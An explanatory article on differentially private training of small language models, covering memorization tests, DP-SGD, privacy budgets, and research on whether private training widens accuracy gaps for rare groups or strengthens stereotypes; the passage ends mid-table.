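# Privacy-preserving training and fairness in small language models

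## Memorization, private training and two kinds of unfairness

Privacy-preserving training is a family of methods for building a machine-learning model from sensitive data so that outsiders cannot recover individual records from it. For a language model, the records are texts such as messages, medical notes, and web pages that happen to contain someone's phone number. The main methods are differentially private training, which limits how much any one text can change the model, and removing duplicate text before training. Both change what the model learns, and since 2019 researchers have asked whether a private model works worse for some groups of people or produces more stereotyped text about them.

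Much of the practical interest is in small language models, which have up to about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). That is few enough for a model to run on a phone or a single modest processor.

### How a model learns and what it retains

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Training uses a loss, ℒ(θ, x), which is high when the model with parameters θ gives low probability to the tokens that actually come next in a text x. The gradient of the loss, ∇ℒ(θ, x), has one number per parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the gradients over a random batch of texts, moves the parameters a short step in the opposite direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.

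Most of what a language model learns in training is general, such as grammar, common phrases and facts that many texts share. But each training step also makes the texts in its batch slightly more probable, and the model memorizes some of them, meaning that they leave a trace exact enough for an outsider to reproduce them from the finished model or detect that they were used in training.

Extraction is the direct test for memorization. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the next 50. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to the 1-billion-parameter model of the same name, which Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Across about a million training passages, the test found no exact copies and no approximate ones, within an edit distance of 10%.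 Every non-private model in Google's Gemma family showed some memorization.

Measured memorization depends a good deal on which passages are tested. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi used passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection, and have only one continuation there. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the non-private Gemma 2 2B. One completion was the second half of a cryptographic hash, which nobody could guess from a general knowledge of English. Private training therefore reduced memorization of repeated text by about a third but did not come close to eliminating it.

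Membership inference is a subtler attack in which the attacker only guesses whether a given text was in the training data. A simple version guesses "yes" if the model's loss on the text is unusually low for text of that kind. A correct guess can do harm even if the model leaks none of the text. For example, if the training set consists of patients' letters to a clinic, a correct guess reveals that the writer was a patient.

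### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy (DP) puts a ceiling on the success of all such attacks. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Let M be a randomized training procedure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

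Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ is a small allowance for failure, which practitioners usually set below one divided by the number of records.

When ε = 2, the presence of one record can make any outcome at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely (leaving δ aside). If an attack wrongly flags a certain text as a member in 1% of training runs that never included it, it can flag that text in at most about 7.4% of the runs that did. An attacker who starts from even odds can never justifiably be more than about 88% confident about whether the text was included. The bound holds even against someone who knows the training procedure, has the model's parameters and controls all the other records.

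The factor e^ε grows exponentially with ε, so budgets that look similar can give very different guarantees. Xu's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* gives the field's rule of thumb, that ε = 1 is a strong guarantee and ε = 10 a reasonable one when δ is small. But at ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, so the formula alone rules out very little, and the case for such a budget depends on real attackers learning far less than the formula allows.

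*The Unintended Effects of Privacy in Decision and Learning* (Fioretto, 2024) describes two further properties that matter in practice. Privacy budgets add up, so if one computation on the data uses ε₁ and another uses ε₂, together they use at most ε₁ + ε₂. The guarantee also still holds if a developer later modifies the model, for example by compressing it for a phone, as long as the private data isn't used again.

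A value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, each with its own guarantee, and several short documents can share one. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted as a separate record. The privacy budget for a group of records grows in proportion to its size, so the bound for a text that fills seven sequences is closer to ε = 14. Roughly, that bound allows the text's inclusion to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of more than a million.

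Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that, as a consequence, the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence but can generally supply one that occurs in many. The extraction results of Diwan and colleagues are therefore compatible with the guarantee.

A developer could instead treat each document as one record, which would protect all of its sequences together but not the author's other documents. Treating all of a person's text as one record, called user-level privacy, is the strongest of the usual choices. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?*, a guide for practitioners, notes that user-level privacy is more meaningful but harder to achieve, since one person may have contributed thousands of texts.

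The guarantee also covers only the data used in private training. Many developers first train a model on web text without DP (pretraining), then adjust it with DP on a smaller, more sensitive collection (fine-tuning). The private fine-tuning does not remove what the model memorized from the web text.

### DP-SGD step by step

Abadi and colleagues obtained the guarantee by changing the gradient step. Their algorithm, differentially private SGD (DP-SGD), does the following at each step t.

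1. Draw a random batch. Each of the N training examples enters it independently with probability q = L/N, so the batch holds L examples on average.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch, gₜ(xᵢ) = ∇ℒ(θₜ, xᵢ). Ordinary SGD needs only the average.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C: ḡₜ(xᵢ) = gₜ(xᵢ) / max(1, ‖gₜ(xᵢ)‖₂ / C). With C = 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size and one of length 0.5 passes unchanged.
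4. Sum the clipped gradients and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by L and move the parameters against the result, at a learning rate ηₜ.
6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

Steps 3 to 5 together give the update formula:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ · (1/L) · [ Σᵢ ḡₜ(xᵢ) + 𝒩(0, σ²C²I) ]

Clipping prevents any single example from shifting the sum of gradients by more than C, so noise in proportion to C can mask whether that example was included. Clipping can also harm groups unequally, because some groups' texts produce larger gradients than others.

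The accounting in step 6 made the method usable. Adding up the privacy loss over thousands of steps gives an ε too large to be useful. Abadi and colleagues devised a tighter accounting technique, the moments accountant, which tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss. For the same training run of 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it certifies ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34.

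Private training adds noise once per batch, so a larger batch dilutes it. VaultGemma was trained with very large batches, about 518,000 sequences per step for 100,000 steps. Sinha and McKenna report as a key finding that, for a fixed amount of computation, private training calls for a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training. Developers who use DP therefore have a reason to choose small models even when no phone is involved.

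Private training substantially reduces a model's ability. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, VaultGemma scored 39.1% against 61.0% for the non-private Gemma 3 1B. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 11.2% against 39.8%. Gemma 3's newer training recipe accounts for some of that gap, but Sinha and colleagues themselves estimate that private training is roughly five years behind non-private training.

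Deduplication removes exact or near copies of text from the data before training, because models reproduce repeated passages far more readily than unique ones. It gives no formal privacy guarantee. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) aims to improve fairness by adding copies of training sentences in which words that indicate a person's group are swapped, so that "she is a nurse" appears alongside "he is a nurse".

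### Serving a group badly and stereotyping it

A language model can be unfair in two ways, and fixing one may not affect the other. A model has a performance disparity if it works better for some groups than for others. It stereotypes if it assigns higher probability to text that links a group to a stereotype than to equally sensible text that does not.

A hypothetical phone keyboard predicts the next word correctly 18% of the time for people who write American English and 11% of the time for people who write Nigerian English. Its model gives "nurse" the same probability after "he works as a" as after "she works as a", and it favors no stereotype about Nigerians or anyone else. This keyboard has a performance disparity but no stereotyping. Another model could have the opposite problem, predicting equally well for men and women but nearly always making the nurse a woman.

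A disparity between groups may exist even without DP. To isolate the part that DP adds, Fioretto uses excessive risk, which is the private model's expected loss on a group minus the non-private model's expected loss on the same group. If privacy raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.2 for group A and from 3.5 to 4.1 for group B, the excessive risks are 0.2 and 0.6. The difference of 0.4 is the disparate impact of DP, while the initial gap of 0.5 has some other cause.

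When a model makes yes-or-no decisions, researchers have more specific measures. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, define the usual ones in terms of two groups:

- Demographic parity holds if the model gives a positive decision to the same share of each group.
- Equal opportunity holds if, among people who truly merit a positive decision, the model gives it to the same share of each group (equal true positive rates).
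- Equalized odds holds if the true positive rates are equal and the false positive rates are too.

The same set of decisions can satisfy demographic parity but fail equal opportunity and equalized odds. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and that 50 in each group would repay it. In group A, the model approves 40 applicants who would repay and 10 who would not. In group B, it approves 30 who would repay and 20 who would not. It has approved half of each group, so demographic parity holds. But applicants who would repay had an 80% chance of approval in group A and a 60% chance in group B, an equal opportunity gap of 0.2. The false positive rates, 20% and 40%, also differ by 0.2, so equalized odds fails too.

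Demelius and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in practice. A disparate impact of DP-SGD on one measure did not imply a disparate impact on another. These measures apply to language models when researchers use them as classifiers. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, for example, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) turned rows of census and credit data into sentences and asked the models a yes-or-no question about each person.

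### Scoring stereotypes with StereoSet

For stereotyping, one of the most common tests is StereoSet, which Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, built from 16,995 English items on gender, profession, race and religion. Crowdworkers in the United States wrote the items. Each offers three ways to complete or continue a text. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). The test takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as the one it prefers. Three scores follow:

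- The language model score (LMS) is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one. The ideal is 100.
- The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items on which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. The ideal is 50, meaning no preference either way.
- The idealized context association test score (ICAT) combines them: ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50.

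ICAT is 100 for a fluent model with no preference and 0 for one that always takes the stereotype, or always the anti-stereotype. (Nadeem and colleagues compute LMS and SS for each group term, such as "girl", and then average over the terms.)

In a hypothetical example, an ordinary model has an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60, so its ICAT is 90 × 40/50 = 72. After private training, its LMS is 70 and its SS is 54, so its ICAT is 70 × 46/50 = 64.4. Private training has made the model fairer by SS but worse by ICAT, though even a model that picks at random gets a perfect SS of 50.

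Scores from different papers are also not always comparable. In the original scoring, random picking also earns an LMS of 50. Tenorio and colleagues count an item as passed if the better of its two meaningful options beats the unrelated one. Random picking passes two times in three, so it earns an LMS of about 67, which raises their ICAT baseline too.

### Small models on private text

Privacy is a particular problem for small models because of where they run and what developers tune them on. A phone keyboard has to suggest words within milliseconds, so its model runs on the phone. Abadi and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that anyone who holds the device may be able to inspect the model's parameters. Developers also want to tune the model on what users have typed, which is often very private, because web text doesn't closely match how people write to their friends.

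Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2025) report in *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* that Microsoft had already used DP to train production models for its SwiftKey keyboard on recent typing data. They then built a successor of about 6 megabytes, pretrained it on public text and fine-tuned it with DP on the typing of up to 6.8 million users. DP treated each user's data as a single record, with ε = 14 and δ = 10⁻⁸, a nominally loose privacy budget. It cut next-word accuracy from 17.05% to 16.31% with the smaller of their two training sets, but only from 17.27% to 17.17% with the larger one.

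Microsoft is still developing SwiftKey for Android, and Gangwar (2026) found a new offline dictation mode in the September beta, as described in *SwiftKey's answer to Gboard's Rambler mode has one big privacy advantage*. But Microsoft announced in June that it would withdraw the iPhone version from the App Store on October 5, according to Sina's *微软砍掉 iOS 端 SwiftKey 输入法* (2026).

Google's Gboard is the larger case. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every production language model in Gboard that learned from user data used DP and federated learning, in which phones compute updates and send those instead of the text. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Google has since put into production. Phones now encrypt training text and upload it to sealed server hardware, where only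 programs on a public log can decrypt it. The training algorithm is related to DP-SGD but coordinates the noise across steps, and the privacy guarantee covers each device's whole contribution.

In a live test with 3.5 million devices per arm, an English model from the new system matched the existing model on typing speed and on how often users changed its suggestions, with a privacy budget one third the size. (Google states the budget in a unit other than ε; at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the standard conversion gives an ε of about 4.7, down from 8.3.) Average typing results can stay the same even when they improve for one group and worsen for another.

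The new system also changes whose typing the model learns from. For a Japanese model, the old system used only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices, and it favored phones that were often idle on a charger and Wi-Fi, or idle at hours when few others were. The new system used 17.8 million devices, each equally often.

So far Google has used the new system for models of up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. VaultGemma is a research release with open weights, and as of May 2026 Tenorio and colleagues knew of no other public large language model pretrained with DP-SGD. Evidence about private pretraining at that scale therefore comes from a single model. The private models that people use every day are far smaller, and outside researchers cannot see the text they are trained on.

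## The view that private training costs rare groups most

The differential privacy guarantee keeps a model from learning much about a way of writing that appears in only a few training texts, but this limit weakens quickly as the number of such texts grows. In many experiments, private models also lose more accuracy on groups with hundreds or thousands of training examples than on larger groups. Researchers who expect DP-SGD to widen performance disparities attribute this extra loss to clipping and noise.

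### What clipping and noise do to a rare group

A hypothetical batch contains 100 texts, 90 in a common variety of English and 10 in a rare one. The model predicts the common texts fairly well, so each of their gradients has length 1. It predicts the rare texts badly, and each of their gradients has length 4. For simplicity, all gradients within a group point in the same direction, and the two groups' directions are perpendicular.

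Ordinary SGD sums the gradients. The common texts contribute 90 and the rare texts contribute 10 × 4 = 40, so the step points about 24 degrees away from the common direction, toward the rare one. DP-SGD with C = 1 leaves the common gradients unchanged and cuts every rare gradient to a quarter of its length. The rare texts then contribute only 10, and the step turns only about 6 degrees toward the rare direction. Clipping removes the effect of the rare group's large errors, which had partly made up for its small numbers.

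DP-SGD then adds noise with standard deviation σC in every direction. The table gives the result for σ = 5, and also for a higher limit of C = 4, which clips none of these gradients.

| | Common pull | Rare pull | Noise in each direction | Average turn toward the rare group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 90 | 40 | 0 | 24° |
| DP-SGD, C = 1 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 6° |
| DP-SGD, C = 4 | 90 | 40 | 20 | 24° |

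With C = 1, the noise is one eighteenth the size of the common group's pull but half the size of the rare group's. On about one step in 44, the noise outweighs the rare group's pull and moves the model in the opposite direction. This practically never happens to the common group.

Raising the limit C to 4 restores the direction of the step, but the noise grows in proportion. The rare group's pull is still only twice the noise, while the common group's pull drops from 18 times the noise to 4.5 times. A developer who chooses C by average accuracy therefore has a reason to prefer the lower limit, even though it tilts every step away from the rare group.

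Noise averages out over many training steps, but the bias from clipping does not. If the gradients stayed the same, the signal-to-noise ratio would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so the rare group would need 81 steps to get as clear a signal as the common group gets in one. Each step uses up some of the privacy budget.

### The 2019 experiments

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to show in trained networks that private training reduces accuracy most for rare groups. Their cleanest test used the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500, left the other digits at about 6,000 each, and applied clipping and noise separately and together. With both applied, the privacy budget was ε = 6.23.

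| Training | Accuracy on the rare digit 8 |
|---|---|
| No clipping, no noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% |

Accuracy on the digit 2, which was common, fell only from 99% to 98%. Clipping and noise each did little harm alone, and the damage came from combining them. As in the worked example, clipping shrinks the rare group's pull on the model, and the noise then outweighs what is left.

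The gradients also fit this account. In ordinary training, the average gradient of the rare digit started at a length of about 12 and fell below 1 within ten passes through the data. With clipping and noise, it reached 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes. The model couldn't learn the digit, so its errors on that digit stayed large and clipping kept shrinking the digit's gradients sharply.

In the most relevant language test, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a small recurrent network of 4.7 million parameters to classify tweets as positive or negative. The data contained 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African American English, each set half positive and half negative. They trained one model without privacy and two private models, with ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99. All of the models learned the Standard American English tweets almost perfectly, but the private models lost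 much more accuracy on the African American English tweets than the non-private one did.

However, after two days of private training failed to match the ordinary model, the researchers made the task easier by adding a special emoji to each tweet with 90% probability. Each combination of sentiment and dialect had its own emoji. By their figures, each emoji for Standard American English appeared in about 27,000 tweets and each one for African American English in about 450. Much of the task was therefore learning what four emojis meant. The models could mostly ignore the wording, so the result is weaker evidence about dialect than it looks. It is rather good evidence about rarity, though, because private training worked poorly even with an almost perfect clue when the clue was uncommon.

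Other tests in the paper showed the same pattern. In a gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, DP reduced accuracy more for the darker faces. In an age classifier evaluated on 72 subgroups by age, gender and skin color, DP tended to reduce accuracy most for the subgroups where the model trained without DP was already least accurate.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained a language model, a network of 10 million parameters that learned to predict the next word from the Reddit posts of 80,000 users. Its average accuracy was a little over 18% both with and without DP. But the private model used a smaller range of words and did worse for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. The two models did about equally well for people with very large vocabularies. The private model did much better for people with tiny ones, largely because preprocessing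 had replaced their emojis and symbols with a single placeholder that was trivial to predict. The privacy budget was above the researchers' usual ceiling of 10. The experiment shows that accuracy can shift between users while the average stays about the same, but it is hard to say that the shift disadvantaged any recognizable group.

### Tests on blogs and reviews

Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, used a setup closer to current practice. They used DP to fine-tune the last layers of DistilBERT, a compact language model already pretrained on public text. One task was to tell blog posts about technology from posts about the arts, and another was to judge the sentiment of British and American product reviews. They divided writers into four groups, by gender and by whether the writer was over 35, and measured the gap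 in F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups. They ran a similar test on celebrity photographs, in which a model had to recognize hair color and blond men were the smallest group.

| Gap between best and worst group | No DP | ε ≈ 9 | ε ≈ 5 | ε ≈ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs, ordinary objective | 0.108 | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.136 |
| British reviews, ordinary objective | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.037 |
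| Faces, ordinary objective | 0.556 | 0.746 | 0.734 | 0.770 |
| Blogs, group-robust objective | 0.078 | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.077 |
| Faces, group-robust objective | 0.514 | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.056 |

With the ordinary training objective, DP widened the gap in every row. The increases on text were modest (0.03 or 0.04 for blogs and at most 0.02 for British reviews), and each figure is an average over only three runs. The gap didn't grow steadily as privacy became stricter. For blogs, it jumped when DP was introduced and then narrowed slightly.

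The group-robust objective minimizes the loss of whichever group is currently worst off, so the developer needs to know each training example's group. With this objective, DP mostly narrowed the gap between groups, and almost closed it for faces. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the noise limits overfitting, which would otherwise keep group-robust training from working. But the gap narrowed partly because performance fell overall. On American reviews, the group-robust model's average F1 score fell from 0.899 without DP to 0.342 at ε ≈ 1.

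Islam, Wang and colleagues likewise found in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (2024) that DP can worsen group bias when developers fine-tune a pretrained language model as a classifier. More recently, Demelius and colleagues repeated the comparison on six image and tabular datasets at ε = 5. DP significantly widened the accuracy gap on four of the six, so the effect is common, but developers can't assume it will occur in a particular case. Tuning the training settings for DP didn't reliably remove the effect.

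### Causes other than group size

Being small is neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to lose accuracy under private training. In a test on photographs of plants and animals, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that accuracy on reptiles, a relatively rare class, was high with and without DP. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, Xu, Du and Wu (2020) found a case that reversed the expected pattern, in which the ordinary model was less accurate for women but private training reduced accuracy more for men.

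Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, worked out what else matters. They approximated how one step of DP-SGD changes a group's loss and split the group's excessive risk into a part due to clipping and a part due to noise. When the learning rate η is small, the main part of the clipping term for a group a is

η · ⟨gₐ, g − ḡ⟩

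where gₐ is the group's average gradient, and g and ḡ are the average gradients of the whole dataset before and after clipping. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is zero for perpendicular directions. In the worked example, g = (0.9, 0.4) and ḡ = (0.9, 0.1), so clipping removes (0, 0.3). For the common group, with gₐ = (1, 0), the term is zero. For the rare group, with gₐ = (0, 4), it is 1.2η. An unclipped step would have lowered the rare group's loss by 1.6η, so clipping has destroyed three quarters of its progress and none of the common group's.

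The noise term is

(η²/2) · Tr(Hₐ) · C²σ²

Here Hₐ is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how sharply the group's loss curves as the parameters change, and its trace, Tr(Hₐ), adds up the curvature over all the parameters. A random change to the parameters raises a group's loss much more in a narrow valley than in a broad one.

These terms can be large when the input values are large or when an example is close to the decision boundary, where the model gives two answers similar probabilities. In a simple linear classifier, an example's gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the input, so large input values produce large gradients. They also increase the curvature. Closeness to the boundary matters because the curvature grows with 1 − Σfₖ², where fₖ is the probability the model gives to answer k. This is 0.5 for probabilities of 50% and 50%, and about 0.02 for 99% and 1%. Noise is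 much more likely to flip a close decision than a clear one. A well-represented group can therefore still suffer because its cases are hard for the model. In their experiments, Tran and colleagues found that relative group size may not be a major factor.

Their mathematics is weaker evidence for this than the experiments are. To prove when clipping hurts one group more than another, they assumed a convex loss, meaning one with a single valley, which neural networks don't have. The resulting condition is also very hard to meet. If the groups make up 10% and 90% of the data, C = 1, and the common group's gradients have length 1, the condition holds only when the rare group's average gradient is longer than about 50. In the worked example that length is 4, yet clipping plainly harms the rare group.

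### Gradient misalignment

Clipping shortens a batch's total gradient and changes its direction. The angle between the gradients before and after clipping is called gradient misalignment. Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* that this is the main source of disparate impact. In the worked example, clipping shortens the total gradient from about 98 to 91 and turns it by nearly 18 degrees. Raising the learning rate by about 9% would offset the shortening, but no change to the learning rate can correct the direction.

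Esipova and colleagues tested the two errors separately on handwritten digits, again with few examples of 8 but this time without noise. One model took steps with the right direction and the clipped length, and another took steps with the clipped direction and the right length. The model with the wrong length reached 99.0% accuracy on the digit 2 and 93.5% on the 8. The model with the wrong direction reached 96.8% and 84.1%, and its loss on the 8 was about a hundred times as high as the first model's. Several researchers have since proposed modified clipping methods that reduce the error in direction.

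It is less clear how much of the harm comes from noise. Esipova and colleagues argue that noise errors tend to cancel out over training while direction errors accumulate. That is true if training runs long enough, but the privacy budget limits the number of steps, and in the 2019 experiment clipping alone lowered accuracy on the rare digit by only four points.

Recent evidence from language models also points to noise. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with clipping alone against models fine-tuned with full DP-SGD at ε = 5. It reports that on MNLI, a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, adding noise cut accuracy from 86.3% to 73.8% for Gemma 2 2B, from 80.7% to 47.4% for Llama 3.2 1B, and from 63.9% to 32.4% for VaultGemma, which is no better than guessing. These figures are averages over all groups,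 so they show that noise can greatly reduce accuracy in small language models but not which groups are most affected.

The size of the disparity also varies widely between similar experiments. With private training, accuracy on the rare digit fell by 20 points in the 2019 test, 58 in Esipova and colleagues' main test, and 68 in Xu, Du and Wu's test. The disparity ran in the same direction in all three, but these results give little basis for predicting its size in a new model.

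### A theory of two-layer networks

In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) extended the explanation to networks with non-convex loss. They studied a small image-style classifier with two classes. Each example has two patches, one containing a feature that reveals the class and the other containing only random noise. Each class has a common feature and a rare one, which define a majority and a minority group.

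Their central quantity is the feature-to-noise ratio, F = ‖u‖/σₙ, where ‖u‖ is the strength of a group's feature and σₙ is the standard deviation of the privacy noise in each update. With a, b and c for factors that the theorem leaves unspecified, it bounds a group's loss after T steps by the sum of three terms:

- **Error that training removes:** L₀ · exp(−a · Λγ‖u‖²T/m), where L₀ is the loss at the start
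- **Error from limited data:** b / (√n · γΛ)
- **Error from privacy noise:** c · m / (ΛγF)

Here γ is the group's share of the n training examples, m is the number of filters the network has per class, and Λ is a clipping factor, which is smaller for groups with longer gradients. A small share makes all three terms worse. If two groups differ only in that one supplies 90% of the data and the other 10%, the privacy term is nine times as large for the smaller group.

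Training for longer shrinks the first term, but more slowly for a group with a small share. For a fixed privacy budget, more steps also require more noise at each step, so the third term grows with the square root of T. The best time to stop for the majority may be too early for the minority, but training further would raise the privacy error for both.

Xu and Chen also derived a lower bound on the expected loss, because upper bounds alone can't prove that one group does worse when the true loss could lie well below them. The lower bound's privacy term is likewise larger for groups with a small share or a low feature-to-noise ratio. In a simulation with four groups, the gaps in loss between groups widened as they added noise.

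Long gradients mean something slightly different here than in the earlier accounts. A stronger feature produces longer gradients, which DP-SGD clips more, but the feature's strength more than offsets the extra clipping, so the privacy term still shrinks as the feature gets stronger. Groups with faint or rare features are therefore the ones at risk.

The theory also covers the usual remedy of pretraining on public data and fine-tuning with DP. Xu and Chen modeled a mismatch between the public and private data by rotating the private features. A larger rotation raises the bound on the loss after fine-tuning, and beyond a certain angle pretraining can be worse than starting from scratch. In a test with photographs, a privately fine-tuned network scored 91% when the private images had the same orientation as the public ones, 66% when they were rotated by 22.5 degrees and 43% when they were rotated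 by 45 degrees. Such a mismatch also makes ordinary fine-tuning less accurate, so not all of the drop is due to privacy.

For language, the worry is that public web text resembles some people's private writing much more than others'. Pretraining would then help most those whose dialect is already common on the web, and the rest would depend more on the private stage, where rare patterns are hardest to learn. This is an extrapolation, and the theory rests on assumptions that a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) doesn't meet:

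- The network has a single trained layer and chooses between two classes. A transformer has many layers and chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.
- It processes each patch separately, whereas a transformer combines information from the whole text.
- Each example contains exactly one useful feature, and the features of different groups are perpendicular.
- Each batch contains at least a fixed fraction of the whole dataset.

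Xu and Chen leave transformers to future work. The assumption of perpendicular features probably matters most, because dialects of English share most of their grammar and vocabulary. If the two groups in the worked example pulled the model in directions 60 degrees apart instead of 90, the common texts would help the rare ones too, and a clipped step would keep about 65% of the rare group's progress, up from 25%.

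### From classifiers to language models

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, often of images or tables, so it may not apply to models that write text. A rare digit may share little with other digits, but text in a rare dialect consists largely of words that are common throughout the training data. Many of the worst results also come from networks trained from scratch, whereas developers usually start with a pretrained language model.

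Predicting the next token is a classification task with one class per token, and some tokens have far more examples than others. In *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance*, Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer (2025) built a simple model of this imbalance. The basic private algorithm reached 100% training accuracy on the most common class, which had 1,024 examples, but 0% on classes with 128 examples each. A private version of Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, reached 87.5% on the most common class and 47% on the 128-example classes after the researchers corrected it for the added noise.

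When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, the effect was similar but milder. For a token that occurred about 30,000 times, the basic algorithm reached 66% and the alternatives 73% to 75%. All of them did about equally badly on the rarest tokens. But the experiment compared private algorithms only with one another, so it doesn't measure how much harm privacy itself does. Rare tokens also aren't the same as rare groups of people. Someone can write a minority dialect almost entirely in common words, and poor prediction of rare words may hurt specialists in every group.

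Another reply is that private language models do tend toward what is most common when they write. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned five large language models on three text collections at four levels of privacy. Under stronger privacy, the models' texts were at least 77% shorter, had word pairs that were at least 10% less varied, and contained more grammatical errors. These results fit the smaller vocabulary of the private Reddit model. Mireshghallah, Inan and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Regularization*, already treated unequal effects on subgroups of users as a known drawback of DP in language models and looked for other methods partly for that reason.

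Less varied output would do the most harm to people whose usage is furthest from the average, if the same loss of variety affects how well a model predicts their writing. None of these experiments tested this directly by fine-tuning a current small model with and without DP and comparing the change in next-word loss for speakers of different dialects.

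## The view that private fine-tuning strengthens stereotypes

Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024), in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, argue that private fine-tuning makes a language model more stereotyped because text that contradicts a stereotype is rarer than text that fits it. For example, a training collection may contain as much text about men as about women and still mention nine female nurses for every male one. The model predicts the rarer text worse, so that text produces longer gradients. Clipping and noise therefore reduce what the model learns from it more than what it learns from common text, as they do with text about a rare group.

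### How clipping can exaggerate an association

A hypothetical model has one adjustable number, which sets the probability p that "she" rather than "he" follows "the nurse said that". The next word is "she" in 90 of its 100 training texts and "he" in the other 10. Each "she" text pushes p up with a gradient of length 1 − p, and each "he" text pushes it down with a gradient of length p. In ordinary training, these pushes balance at p = 0.9, since 90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9, and the model matches its data.

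With a clipping limit of C = 0.1, each of the ten "he" texts contributes a gradient of at most 0.1, for a total of at most 1. The 90 "she" texts balance that total when each contributes about 0.011, which happens when the model's probability of "she" is p ≈ 0.989. Clipping alone has raised a 90% association to 99%, and longer training won't correct it because training converges to this value. A limit of 0.5 would give 94%, and a limit of 0.9 or more would cause no distortion.

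In a real language model, the effect could be much weaker. DP-SGD clips the gradient of a whole training text, in which the pronoun may be one token among hundreds. The other tokens largely determine the gradient's length, so a surprising "he" may barely change how much clipping removes. The argument works only if texts that contradict stereotypes have noticeably longer gradients.

### The DistilGPT2 experiment

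Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text with 1.81 million rows. They did this without DP and with several privacy budgets, using a private version of the Adam optimizer and C = 0.1. The private models reached a perplexity of about 30 to 35, compared with about 20 for the ordinary one. (A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.)

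They measured gender bias in six ways.

| Measure | Prompts | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 468 pairs, such as "The woman should work as a" and "The man should work as a" | Average absolute difference in toxicity between the two completions |
| Sentiment | The same pairs | Average absolute difference in negative sentiment |
| Occupations | The same pairs | For each occupation word, the difference between how often it appears with male and with female words |
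| Gender count | 324 gender-neutral prompts about professions | Distance from one half of the male share of gendered words |
| KL divergence | Sentences that differ only in a phrase such as "the man" or "the woman" | Difference between the two sets of next-word probabilities |
| Hellinger distance | The same sentences | The same difference, on another scale |

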